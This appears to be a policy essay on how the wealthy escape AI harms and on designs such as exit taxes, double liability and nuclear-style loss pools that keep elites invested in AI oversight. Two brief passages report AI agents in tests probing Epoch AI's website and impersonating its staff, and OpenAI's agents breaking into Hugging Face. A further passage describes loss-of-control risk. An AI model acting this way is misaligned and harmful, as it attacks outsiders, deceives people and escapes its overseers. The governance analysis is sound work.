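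The rich can partly escape AI-enabled fraud. According to Epoch AI, American adults could pick out AI-generated images from early versions of Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, but they manage only 54 per cent with models released since 2025, when guessing would give 50. A rich family can pay someone to ring back and check before any money moves. Such checks don't always work for large organisations. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Arup survived the loss, but a pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice may never recover.

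Money buys more protection against cyberattacks, but the protection has gaps. A large bank can hire good defenders and use the best models to find its own weak points before criminals do. It can't do the same for every supplier, customer and power company it relies on. An organisation can also be targeted without having enemies. In October 2026, AI agents taking part in an outside company's alignment test probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

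With an engineered disease, timing matters more than money. Wealthy people could retreat to a remote house, as some did during Hamburg's 1892 cholera epidemic, but only if they learned about the outbreak before they caught the disease. That warning would probably come from public laboratories and hospitals. They would then need food, power and medicine for months, and each delivery could bring in the infection. They might get a vaccine early, but only after scientists had developed one.

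Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them and people can no longer stop them. It is the hardest of these harms to escape, because a system that could overcome governments could presumably reach a private island. Wealth might even make its owner a target, since the system could use her money and data centres. An owner who expects to stay in control of her own systems will worry less, but she may be wrong, and other people's systems could still harm her.

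Fear may not make the rich support oversight of AI. The rich can avoid much of the harm from AI fraud, which is already taking people's money. They couldn't escape a loss of control over AI, but many people doubt that it will ever happen. A billionaire who thinks the danger is close to zero has little selfish reason to pay for oversight, even if no bunker would protect against it.

Elites may therefore mainly support oversight of catastrophic risks. The White House accord of September 2026 fits this, since it singles out dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But governments would treat those as security threats anyway, so the accord is only weak evidence about what its signatories fear.

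### What a stake is worth

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

stake = probability × loss × (1 − share of the loss that private protection removes)

Suppose a very rich woman has a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion in an AI disaster. Without protection, her expected loss is $100 million. If she can buy protection that removes 90 per cent of the loss, her expected loss falls to $10 million. Now suppose that effective oversight would prevent the disaster but cost her $50 million through higher taxes or lower profits. If she considers only her own money, she supports oversight when she has no protection and opposes it when she does. Her view changes at the point where protection removes half the loss, since her expected loss is then $50 million, the same as the cost of oversight.

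The disaster is equally likely in both cases and equally bad for everyone else, and only her own exposure has changed. If AI makes private protection cheaper, support for oversight could fall even among people whose view of the technology's danger hasn't changed.

The example overstates the value of oversight, because real inspectors would only reduce the risk. If they halved it, oversight would be worth $50 million to her without any protection, and she would be indifferent. But weakening oversight could give her a reason to support it again. If the lack of inspectors raised the chance of disaster from 1 to 10 per cent, her stake would return to $100 million even with 90 per cent protection, though by then it might be too late to build a good regulator.

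She also has to guess how well her protection works. If she believes it removes 90 per cent of the loss but it really removes 40 per cent, her true stake is $60 million, and opposing oversight is a mistake even on selfish grounds. People can easily make this mistake, because nobody can properly test a shelter against a disease that doesn't exist yet, and the companies that sell shelters have no reason to discourage buyers. She could also underestimate her protection and support rules she doesn't need.

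The owner of an AI company, by contrast, gains by opposing oversight if lighter rules would add $500 million to his fortune, even if a disaster could wipe out his unprotected stake of $100 million. He can lose only what he has, while a disaster could do far more harm to other people, and he won't bear most of that harm unless liability rules make him pay for it. He may also believe that a competitor will build the dangerous system if he doesn't. Rules for his company alone would then hardly make him safer, so he might accept only rules that also bind his competitors.

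No formula can fully account for a disaster that might kill a rich person. Most people would give up more than money to save their children, and some care what happens to strangers. But an elite that cared only about its own survival could still support oversight of engineered diseases while doing nothing about fraud against pensioners.

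## Designs that close or narrow the exit

A government that worries about rich people leaving a shared institution can ban the private substitute, restrict who can sell it, charge people for leaving, or require them to stay. Governments have tried all of these with schools, hospitals and city councils. None did so to protect a regulator, so any lesson for AI oversight is an inference.

### Finland's free schools

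Until the 1970s, Finland split children at about age eleven. Some went to grammar schools, many of them private and fee-charging, and the others to schools that didn't lead to university. The left had wanted one common school since the 1940s. The right and the grammar schools called the idea socialist and warned that standards would fall.

Parliament passed the reform in 1968, and the government introduced it region by region between 1972 and 1977. It started with the north, which was "considered to require the reform most, and to resist it least", according to the Centre for Public Impact. The new schools kept three levels of mathematics and foreign languages, and the highest level matched what grammar schools had taught. Ambitious parents therefore lost less than they had feared, at least until the government abolished the levels in 1985.

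Finland allows private schools, as AACRAO, an American association of university registrars, points out, despite occasional claims that it abolished them. But it made them hard to run as a business. Under Finlex's *Basic Education Act* (1998), as amended to 2010, an association or foundation needs a government licence to open a school. It usually has to show an educational or cultural need and reach an agreement with the local authority. It may not seek a profit, and the government can withdraw the licence. Teaching, textbooks and a daily meal are free, and the state funds licensed private schools much as it funds municipal ones.

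Rich families can still opt out of shared schools. The Act requires children to learn but not to attend school, so parents can hire tutors as long as the municipality can supervise their children's progress. A few very small schools operate without a licence, but they get no public money and can't issue certificates. Private schools that teach in a foreign language may charge moderate fees. Education Profiles' *Non-State Actors in Education* describes international schools that prepare pupils for foreign diplomas, which suit families that expect to move abroad.

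A more common way to exit is within the public system. Parents can apply to a school outside their neighbourhood, and classes that specialise in a subject such as music may select children by an aptitude test. Researchers have found that these classes in Finnish cities draw more children from well-off homes. Children from richer and poorer families may therefore attend the same school but hardly ever share a classroom.

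The reform reached some regions years before others, so the economists Tuomas Pekkarinen, Roope Uusitalo and Sari Kerr could compare boys who went through the old and new schools. They found that the reform weakened the link between fathers' and sons' incomes by about a quarter. Nobody seems to have measured whether it also made powerful parents press harder for good public schools. Finland has the arrangement that Korpi and Palme's argument about universal benefits would support, but rich families may stay in its schools because the schools are good, rather than the schools being good because rich families stay.

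A similar rule for AI would restrict the sale of protection that only some people can get. The law could require a developer whose model finds security holes to offer it to hospitals and small firms on the same terms as to large banks. Any complaints from the banks' experts would then be about a defence that everyone used. But a bank could still build its own defences, much as a Finnish family can hire a tutor. Criminals would also benefit if the rule delayed the bank's protection while the developer prepared to serve everyone else.

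### Private health insurance in Canada

Quebec went further than Finland by banning the sale of insurance for treatment that the public health plan already covered. The law still allowed patients to pay doctors who had left the plan.

That gap matters for elite exit because the ban kept the middle class in the public plan but let the people with the most influence leave. Suppose an operation costs $20,000 and one adult in 100 needs it each year. An insurer could cover every adult for a little over $200 each per year. Without insurance, a patient has to pay the whole $20,000 at once, which a millionaire can do and a nurse can't. Justice Marie Deschamps of the Supreme Court of Canada observed that only the very wealthy could reasonably afford entirely private care.

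Other provinces narrowed the exit differently. Ontario, Manitoba and Nova Scotia forbade doctors outside the public plan to charge more than the plan paid, so rich patients couldn't outbid others and doctors had no financial reason to leave the plan. Saskatchewan, New Brunswick and Newfoundland were open to private care. Canadians in any province could still go to an American hospital if they had enough money.

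In *Chaoulli v. Quebec*, George Zeliotis, who had waited for hip surgery, and Jacques Chaoulli, a doctor who wanted to open a private hospital, challenged Quebec's ban. Echoing Hirschman's worry, some of the government's expert witnesses argued that the most influential people would stop pressing for a better public service if they could buy private insurance. One of these witnesses, Theodore Marmor, conceded that he had no direct evidence for this.

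Deschamps gave the argument little weight. She reasoned that Quebeckers couldn't abandon the public plan because they had to take part in it, and that the provinces open to private care showed no special defects. Neither point fully answers the witnesses. People who pay taxes for a hospital they never use may well stop complaining about its waiting lists, even though they remain in the plan. The open provinces are small and may have had too few private doctors for insurers to do much business.

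The outcome depended heavily on which side bore the burden of proof. The trial judge expected Zeliotis and Chaoulli to show that private insurance would solve the problem of waiting lists, and upheld the ban. Deschamps required Quebec to show that a total ban was necessary, and Quebec could not. Evidence on elite engagement is so thin that whichever side bore the burden would probably lose. A government that restricts private AI protection to keep the powerful interested in public oversight should expect the same difficulty in court.

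The court struck down the ban in June 2005 by four votes to three. Two of the dissenters, Ian Binnie and Louis LeBel, quoted in PNHP's *From Chaoulli v. Quebec*, noted that the right to buy insurance would help only Quebeckers "who can qualify" for it. According to Policy Options, only three of the seven judges found a breach of the Canadian Charter, because Deschamps, the fourth judge in the majority, relied on Quebec's charter. The ruling therefore didn't bind the other provinces. British Columbia's courts upheld that province's restrictions in 2020 and 2022.

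Quebec had asked for a temporary stay within weeks, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket, and it used the time to concede as little as it could. In 2006 it allowed private insurance for hip and knee replacements and cataract surgery, but hardly anyone sold it. The same law guaranteed a maximum waiting time for those operations, with the public plan paying for treatment elsewhere if a patient waited too long. So two people who wanted to leave the queue did more to shorten it than to create a private market, which is some support for the view that the power to leave strengthens accountability.

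The court found that the ban infringed the right to personal inviolability because patients who couldn't get timely public treatment also couldn't insure themselves for private treatment.

An AI rule could easily repeat Quebec's mistake of closing the exit to the wrong people. If a law restricts which models a company can sell but not which it can use, a small business can't buy a powerful system that the developer's own managers use every day.

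### Officials' children in Uttar Pradesh

In August 2015, Justice Sudhir Agarwal of India's Allahabad High Court tried directly to stop powerful people from opting out of state schools. He was hearing petitions about teacher recruitment in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. According to the legal news site One Law Street, he said the state's primary schools served about 90 per cent of the children concerned. He found that these schools often lacked drinking water and toilets, and that some held classes in the open air.

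Agarwal thought the obvious cause was that district administrators and police chiefs sent their children to private schools, so they had no reason to see how the public ones worked. The Week found that even the state's two junior ministers for primary education had chosen private schools for their children.

His order required government employees, elected representatives, judges and anyone else who drew a salary or benefit from public funds to send their children to state primary schools. Anyone who refused was to pay the government an amount equal to the private school's fees every month, and could also lose pay increments and chances of promotion. The chief secretary, the state's most senior official, had six months to arrange this.

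The suggested fine would have been hardest on government workers with little money or influence. The Week describes a government messenger who earned 6,000 rupees a month and still paid for private schooling. If his fees were 500 rupees a month, an equal fine would have taken another twelfth of his pay. A minister with family money could have paid the fine and kept his children in private school. Rich people outside government would have paid no fine, however much influence they had.

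None of this came into force. The official who had to write the penalties would have been subject to them, as would the colleagues and politicians he worked with. The advocate Shiv Kumar Tripathi asked the High Court to punish the state for contempt, but the court declined in August 2018, reasoning that the state only had to file a compliance report. ThePrint's *UP officials' kids don't go to govt schools* reports that India's Supreme Court issued a contempt notice to the chief secretary in February 2019. More than six years later, the campaigner Sandeep Pandey was still urging the state to obey, according to Counterview's *Implement Justice Sudhir Agarwal's order* (2025).

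The idea remains popular. In August 2026 the activist Abhijeet Dipke argued that village schools would "magically" improve if ministers' children attended them, as News Arena's *Dipke calls for govt school admission of ministers’ kids* (2026) reports. He may be right, but no one carried out the Allahabad order, so it provides no evidence either way. The order also raised an objection about liberty, which an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper DNA framed as judicial overreach. Children who had not chosen their parents' jobs would have suffered if the school was bad.

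The United States Congress has been subject to a milder rule of this kind. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required members and their personal staff to get any employer health coverage through the insurance exchanges that the Act created for other people. Officials softened the rule before it took effect by letting the government keep paying most of the premium, sending everyone to the small-business exchange in Washington, and letting each member decide which staff it covered. Members still changed their insurance. The rule applied to a small, publicly known group, and journalists and opponents had good reason to check that they complied.

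Lawmakers could write a similar duty for AI. If a tax agency uses a model to select people for audit, its senior officials' own returns could go through the same model. A company that sells hospitals a system for sorting emergency patients could be required to use it in its own staff health plan. Such rules would expose officials and executives to errors they might otherwise never notice, but would not address harm to bystanders. A developer's staff can use their own model without learning whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. The rules also would not expose a minister who never claims disability benefit to the errors of a model that wrongly refuses it.

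### Festivals and warships in Athens

In classical Athens, the rich paid for much of public life directly. Each year the city assigned them about a hundred festival duties, such as recruiting, training and costuming a chorus for the theatre. It also required some of them to equip and command warships for a year. Historians call these duties liturgies.

They were expensive. In a speech that Lysias wrote around 402 BC for a man on trial, the defendant says he spent 3,000 drachmas on a tragic chorus and 36,000 on warships over seven years. A skilled worker earned about one drachma a day. The defendant adds that he spent more than four times what the law required, and asks the jury to remember it.

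Athens had no tax office to determine who was rich. Instead, it had a procedure called the *antidosis*. A man who was assigned a duty could challenge someone he thought was richer to take it over. If the other man refused, the challenger could propose that they exchange all their property and then perform the duty himself. Each could inspect the other's estate and seal the storerooms, and both had to swear to a list of what they owned. If they still disagreed, a jury decided who should pay for the duty.

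The threat of exchange made lying costly. Suppose a man with 4 talents faces a duty that costs 1 talent, and challenges a neighbour who has 10. The neighbour can accept the duty and keep 9, or exchange estates and end up with 4, so he accepts. If the challenger has *a*, the neighbour has *b* and the duty costs *L*, the neighbour takes it on whenever

b − L > a

A rich man gains nothing by challenging a poorer one. If the challenger had 10 talents and the neighbour 4, the neighbour would gladly exchange estates. After paying 1 talent for the duty, the challenger would have 3 talents left, instead of the 9 he would have kept by performing it without a challenge.

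People cheated by hiding what they owned. Coins and loans were easier to hide than land, and a speaker in one surviving case accuses his opponent of breaking the seals on his storerooms and inventing debts. Others used the procedure against their enemies. Demosthenes was about to sue the guardians who had squandered his inheritance when an ally of theirs challenged him to pay for a warship or exchange property. An exchange would have transferred the lawsuit along with the property, so Demosthenes paid 2,000 drachmas towards the ship and went to court.

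The richest also shaped the rules. In the 350s BC, Athens spread the cost of warships over 1,200 men in groups, who at first paid similar amounts regardless of their wealth. Demosthenes later said that this ruined men of moderate means while the wealthiest paid almost nothing. He also said that the wealthiest offered him large sums to drop his proposal in 340 BC to charge by wealth. Making people pay for an institution can also give them a reason to attack it. Some rich Athenians helped overthrow the democracy in 411 BC, partly because they resented paying for its war.

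An AI law could borrow the challenge, though it couldn't sensibly make two companies exchange all their assets. Suppose the developer of the most capable model had to pay for a public testing laboratory. The billed company could name a rival it believed had a stronger, unreleased model, and the rival would have to pay or open its records to an examiner. Competitors know better than most officials what a model of a given size should cost and where engineers have moved. But they would be tempted to use the challenge to learn secrets or tie up a smaller company, as the guardians' ally did to Demosthenes. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, they might also agree not to challenge one another.

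### Roman councillors who fled

Town councillors in the early Roman empire often behaved like Athens's more generous citizens. They paid a fee on taking office and gave their towns baths, theatres and games, and their neighbours honoured them with statues. By the fourth century AD, many councillors were trying to get out of serving.

Councillors now had to collect the emperor's taxes and make up any shortfall from their own property. They also supplied the imperial post and looked after public buildings. Emperors took over much of the cities' land and revenue, so a councillor might bankrupt himself for the imperial treasury without providing anything his neighbours could see. A seat in the Senate or a post in the imperial administration brought more honour and released its holder from the council.

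Emperors responded with laws that bound councillors' sons to the council and ordered officials to bring back those who left. The Theodosian Code, a collection of imperial laws from 438, has 192 laws under the heading of town councillors, more than under any other. They targeted men who had joined the army, entered the Church or taken shelter on a great landowner's estate. Around 370 the emperor Valens ordered officials to drag back councillors who had gone to live with hermits in the Egyptian desert.

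The orator Libanius claimed that the council of Antioch had shrunk from 600 members to about 60, but he was pleading for reform and may have exaggerated. Historians also warn that emperors often repeated a law because someone had petitioned them, so 192 laws don't prove mass flight. But emperors undermined their own rules by continuing to grant the ranks that carried exemption, and the richest and best-connected councillors were the most likely to obtain them. The remaining councillors then had to cover the same taxes with less wealth, which gave them more reason to leave too.

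Both systems used compulsion, so compulsion alone doesn't explain why the Athenian one worked better. An Athenian duty lasted a year, after which the law exempted the man for a time, whereas a Roman duty could last for life and pass to his son. A rich Athenian couldn't easily escape his obligations by rising in rank, and anyone poorer who had been given a duty had a reason to find him. Roman enforcers were officials, who might take a bribe or want a powerful friend.

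Honour persuaded people to spend more than the minimum, which compulsion couldn't do. The backer of a winning chorus could put up a monument, and the one Lysicrates built in the 330s BC still stands near the Acropolis. A generous record could also help a backer before a jury of ordinary citizens. An Athenian who paid for a warship could see the benefit too, because he could watch it leave harbour and knew that the fleet protected the grain ships that fed him. But if misers could safely refuse, the cost would still have fallen on the most public-spirited men, so the city also needed the challenge and the courts.

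The White House accord of September 2026 gave AI executives plenty of honour but imposed no enforceable burden on them. A law could impose one by making them pay for public testing, and officials could honour each payer by naming a laboratory after them. The danger is that an AI company might expect gratitude from a regulator whose laboratory carries its name, much as the defendant in Lysias's speech reminded the jury of his generosity because he hoped to be acquitted.

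### Paying to leave

Roman emperors eventually let some councillors leave their duties if they gave up property, an arrangement resembling a modern exit tax. A law of 361 required a councillor who became a priest without the council's consent to give two thirds of his property to relatives who would take on his duties or, if there were none, to the council.

The American exit tax treats wealthy people who give up their citizenship as if they had sold everything they own the day before. Suppose a founder's shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $10 billion. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, she owes about $2 billion if she stays and sells them. If there were no exit tax, she might give up her citizenship, move to a country that doesn't tax such gains, and sell the shares there. The exit tax means she owes the $2 billion even if she leaves before selling.

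Such a tax protects what the state is already owed. It gives the founder no reason to stay for future gains, and it may even prompt her to leave sooner, before her shares rise further and increase the tax. It also doesn't apply when she moves from California to Texas. In most places economists have studied, few rich people move for tax reasons, so an exit tax may be most useful for making a threat to leave less believable.

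Companies can face exit taxes too. Since 2020, European Union law has required member states to tax firms that move assets out of reach of their tax authorities. With AI, the valuable asset may not exist yet. A developer could leave its current model where it is and train the next one abroad, and tax officials would struggle to value its team's knowledge of how to train it. Even if the developer paid the tax, it would not have to report an accident after leaving.

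States have also abused charges on leaving. Germany introduced a flight tax in 1931 to stop capital from leaving during the Depression, and the Nazi government then used it to strip Jewish refugees of their property. A tax on large unrealised gains, with a high threshold and time to pay, is very different, but a government that can tax departure can also raise the tax for people it dislikes.

### Rules that follow a firm into the market

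Governments can let AI companies move wherever they like and regulate what they sell instead. Finland does something similar with schools by requiring anyone who runs a licensed school for Finnish children to follow Finnish rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, foreign developers that sell models in the Union must generally appoint a representative there. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

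The power of such a rule depends on the size of the market. A developer that earns $2 billion a year from European customers will accept rules that cost it $300 million, but it would leave a small country where it earns $50 million if the rules there cost as much. Small countries therefore have to copy a larger market's rules or act together. A developer may also follow the stricter rules everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

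A market-access rule is harder to evade than a tax on residents, but evasion is still possible. The rule works on developers that want customers, so it is weakest against anyone who wants the model for something else. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A company could therefore train a dangerous model abroad, use it in-house and never sell it in Europe. Someone could also steal the model, or download it from a site that ignores European orders. In any of these cases, the model could still help a criminal attack a hospital in Lyon.

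Ordinary users can lose access to products, as Europeans who had no objection to Meta did when it kept its 2024 image models out of Europe. A rule could also push research to countries with weaker inspectors, even if the resulting products were still sold in the regulated market. European officials can demand documents from a laboratory in another country, but they can't easily inspect it in person, and the local government may not want them to. They would have to rely on the developer's account of what happened there, unless they made access to the laboratory a condition of selling in Europe.

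## Designs that make the powerful share losses

A law can let people leave shared institutions and still make them pay when something fails. Under such a law, a billionaire with private defences against an AI accident would be liable for the damage to other people. American law once made the shareholders of failed banks help cover other people's losses, and it can still require this of the owners of nuclear reactors.

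### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

When a company fails today, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. From the 1860s to 1937, shareholders in a failed American national bank could also owe up to the par value of their shares, the sum printed on them, under a rule called double liability. If the bank failed, a merchant with 50 shares of $100 each lost the shares and could owe its depositors and other creditors up to $5,000 more. By 1930, 34 states applied double liability to the banks they regulated.

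Congress adopted the rule in 1864 without saying how to enforce it. Tufts and Tufts (2021), in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*, describe how officials and courts worked this out over the following decades. The federal bank regulator put a receiver in charge of the failed bank. The receiver sold its assets and, if there was a shortfall, billed the shareholders, sometimes more than once. Late payers owed interest. A shareholder with savings in the bank couldn't deduct them from the bill and had to pay in full, then wait with the other depositors to be repaid.

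Bank shareholders were free to sell, but selling didn't always end their liability. Someone who saw the failure coming and transferred shares to a penniless friend still had to pay, as did people who owned their shares through a holding company. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) notes that in some states a seller remained liable for up to a year if the buyer couldn't pay. A comparable AI rule could hold a founder liable for a flawed model that the company released while he owned shares, even if he sold the shares before anyone found the flaw.

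Receivers collected $95 million of the $181 million they demanded, which made up 16 per cent of what creditors got back. The share collected ranged from 85 per cent in Delaware to 16 per cent in the District of Columbia. A government that billed AI founders after a disaster might collect less, because founders have more places to put their money than a small-town banker had. It could instead require a deposit or a bank guarantee before a model went on sale.

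Double liability may have done more good before banks failed than after. Of the 14,394 national banks that the regulator chartered in its first 72 years, 5,907 closed voluntarily. Managers often owned many of the shares and could see trouble early, and if they closed while the assets still covered the deposits, they owed nothing more. Some researchers see these closures as evidence that the rule worked, though banks could also close for other reasons, such as switching to a state charter.

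### Whether double liability made banks safer

On balance, the evidence suggests that double liability made banks less likely to get into trouble. Aldunate and colleagues studied about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression, comparing limited-liability states such as New Jersey and Virginia with neighbours that had double liability. Banks with limited liability closed, sold themselves to a stronger bank or needed new capital 29 per cent more often. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for local conditions using national banks, which had double liability everywhere.

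Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, are more sceptical. They compared New York banks, which had double liability, with New Jersey banks, which had limited liability. Before the Depression, the double-liability banks held no more cash or capital relative to their assets than the limited-liability banks did. During the Depression, the limited-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months. Anderson and colleagues argue that depositors who expected shareholders to cover losses had less reason to watch their bank, which left it freer to take risks.

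The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in cash or borrowing in 1928, but a bank can match another on both measures and still make worse loans. Their result on bank failures deserves more weight because the rule was meant to prevent failures. Earlier studies had mixed results, however, and one found fewer failures in limited-liability states during the crisis of 1930.

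Bank managers matter most for a comparison with AI executives. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied them in *For Richer, for Poorer*, using a change in New England's marriage laws. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law took effect. A banker who married after the change therefore had less to lose. Banks with such managers borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

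Double liability lost political support partly because it also applied to shareholders who had no control over the banks. Share ownership had spread during the 1920s, and in the Depression many small investors received bills when they were already short of money. After Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, double liability seemed less necessary. Banks could issue new shares without it from that year and remove it from existing shares starting in July 1937. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller later called abandoning it a mistake. *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, by Romano, Enriques and Macey, proposes a new version for the largest financial firms.

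A version for AI companies would work better if it charged founders and directors rather than a teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares. It would also need a formula that isn't based on par value, which is often a fraction of a cent for a modern American share.

### Reactor owners who pay for each other's accidents

A bank shareholder paid only when a bank she partly owned failed. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Congress later amended it, the owner of a nuclear reactor in Georgia can also owe money for an accident in Illinois.

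Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance against harm to outsiders. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large American reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 such reactors, so the two layers together cover about $15.5 billion. The American Nuclear Society gives a total of about $16.1 billion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives more than $16 billion. These totals are probably higher because they include a surcharge for legal costs.

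Suppose an accident costs $8 billion. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $7.5 billion comes to about $79 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe almost $1.6 billion, in annual instalments, even if its own plants had run perfectly.

The Act also protects the owners by limiting what they can owe. Above that limit, Congress would have to decide who pays. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion, several times the American pool. Owners therefore share the cost of accidents up to the limit, but victims and taxpayers would bear most of the cost of one as large as Fukushima.

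Nobody knows how readily owners would pay, because no accident has cost enough to require them to. At Three Mile Island, the worst American accident, the first layer of insurance covered the public's claims of about $71 million.

Sharing losses gives each owner only a small reason to police the others. Suppose better inspections would cost $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of an accident that emptied the pool by 0.1 percentage points. The owner of one reactor would save $158,000 a year on average, so it wouldn't fund the inspections by itself. The owners of all 95 reactors would together save $15 million a year. So they would all gain from a joint inspector, but each would prefer the others to pay for it.

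### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and pass on such lessons.

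Price-Anderson can't have been the main motive, because each owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor for another plant's accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees gives a better explanation in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Owners feared that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against nuclear power as a whole. A careful company's future therefore depended on the worst-run plant in the country.

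Every couple of years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to each plant. They spend about two weeks watching operators, checking maintenance and asking questions. Then they tell the company's chief executive what they found and give the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5.

Rees describes an annual private meeting at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives how each company had scored. An executive could ignore an inspector's letter more easily than a bad score that a roomful of peers had just seen.

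A bad score can also cost a utility money, because its insurer considers the scores when setting premiums. The utilities jointly own this insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and requires them to belong to INPO. American Nuclear Insurers sells the separate Price-Anderson cover for harm to outsiders.

INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's private pressure worked largely because the NRC backed it and could close a plant.

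The public can't see INPO's reports, although NRC staff can. A campaign group sued for copies, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret. Plant staff may speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they say, but people who live near a plant can't tell whether those inspectors are too lenient.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years without being noticed by either INPO, the industry's own inspection body, or the NRC, the federal regulator. Emergency shutdowns had become much rarer across the industry since 1980, but the NRC had also tightened its rules, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement.

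### The AI industry's plan to govern itself

Under the September 2026 accord, the AI companies that signed mostly police themselves. President Trump, however, said of them, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

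A separate plan comes closer to INPO. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, certify auditors and work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, but the founders haven't decided whether it should test models itself.

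| Question | Nuclear power | AI industry's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | INPO teams that include staff from other plants, and public inspectors | The company's own staff and an outside auditor, whom SAFA might certify |
| Who sees the findings? | The plant's owner and the public regulator; other chief executives see the score | A committee of the company's own board; SAFA's rules are undecided |
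| Who pays for harm to outsiders? | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners | The developer, if a court holds it liable |
| Who can order a shutdown? | The public regulator | Nobody under the accord; SAFA's powers are undecided |

The founders modelled SAFA on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). But FINRA relies on the state. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The government wouldn't supervise SAFA, and the founders haven't said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

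The three companies had first wanted federal supervision. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against a standards body. 李 reports that a draft presidential order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. If so, two of the most powerful people in the industry helped block public oversight by speaking against it, without leaving any institution.

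At first, SAFA isn't expected to assess models from Meta or from many developers who release their models openly. Those models might come under its standards later if they became capable enough. But SAFA would set that threshold itself, and some people in the industry worry that the founders could use its rules to keep competitors out.

AI companies have some reason to see themselves as hostages of each other. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it added to the pressure for industry-wide rules. But AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas most electric utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so a company in Ohio could teach one in Pennsylvania how to maintain a valve without losing a customer. One AI company may gain when another has an accident, and none wants a competitor's engineers in its laboratory for two weeks.

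Outside inspectors would avoid that problem but might depend on the company for money. Meta, for example, is the only funder of the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about social media posts. Meta still has to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, though not its wider recommendations. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, one of the board's founding members argues that an AI equivalent should choose its own members and get its money from an industry-wide fund. INPO already works roughly this way, since all its members pay dues and no single plant can cut off its budget.

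AI differs most from nuclear power in lacking a regulator with a clear power to stop an unsafe model. The export controls the government used against Anthropic in June are a clumsy substitute. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California published proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. If lawmakers adopted them, SAFA would have something like the NRC behind it, at least in the state where most of the leading companies work.

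### Losses too large for any company to pay

Neither the accord nor the plan for SAFA would make one AI company pay for another's accident. Cristian Trout (2024) goes further in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposing that the law treat the most serious AI accidents much as it treats nuclear ones. Developers would have to pay for damage up to a limit, even if victims couldn't prove carelessness, and would have to carry insurance.

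A shared pool could be added to this. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the accord could owe up to $20 billion for an accident at any of them. If Meta's model did $60 billion of damage, Anthropic's equal share would be $10 billion. Anthropic's executives would then want to know how well Meta tested its models, and Zuckerberg would find it harder to keep Meta outside a common inspection scheme.

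But the largest losses could exceed all these companies' assets. If an accident has probability p and does damage L, its expected cost to society is pL. A company worth W can't pay more than W, so the most it can expect to pay is

p × min(L, W)

A company worth $1 trillion that risks a $10 trillion disaster therefore faces at most a tenth of the expected cost. The hypothetical $120 billion pool would cover 1.2 per cent of the damage. If the disaster killed the victims, judges and shareholders, nobody would pay damages.

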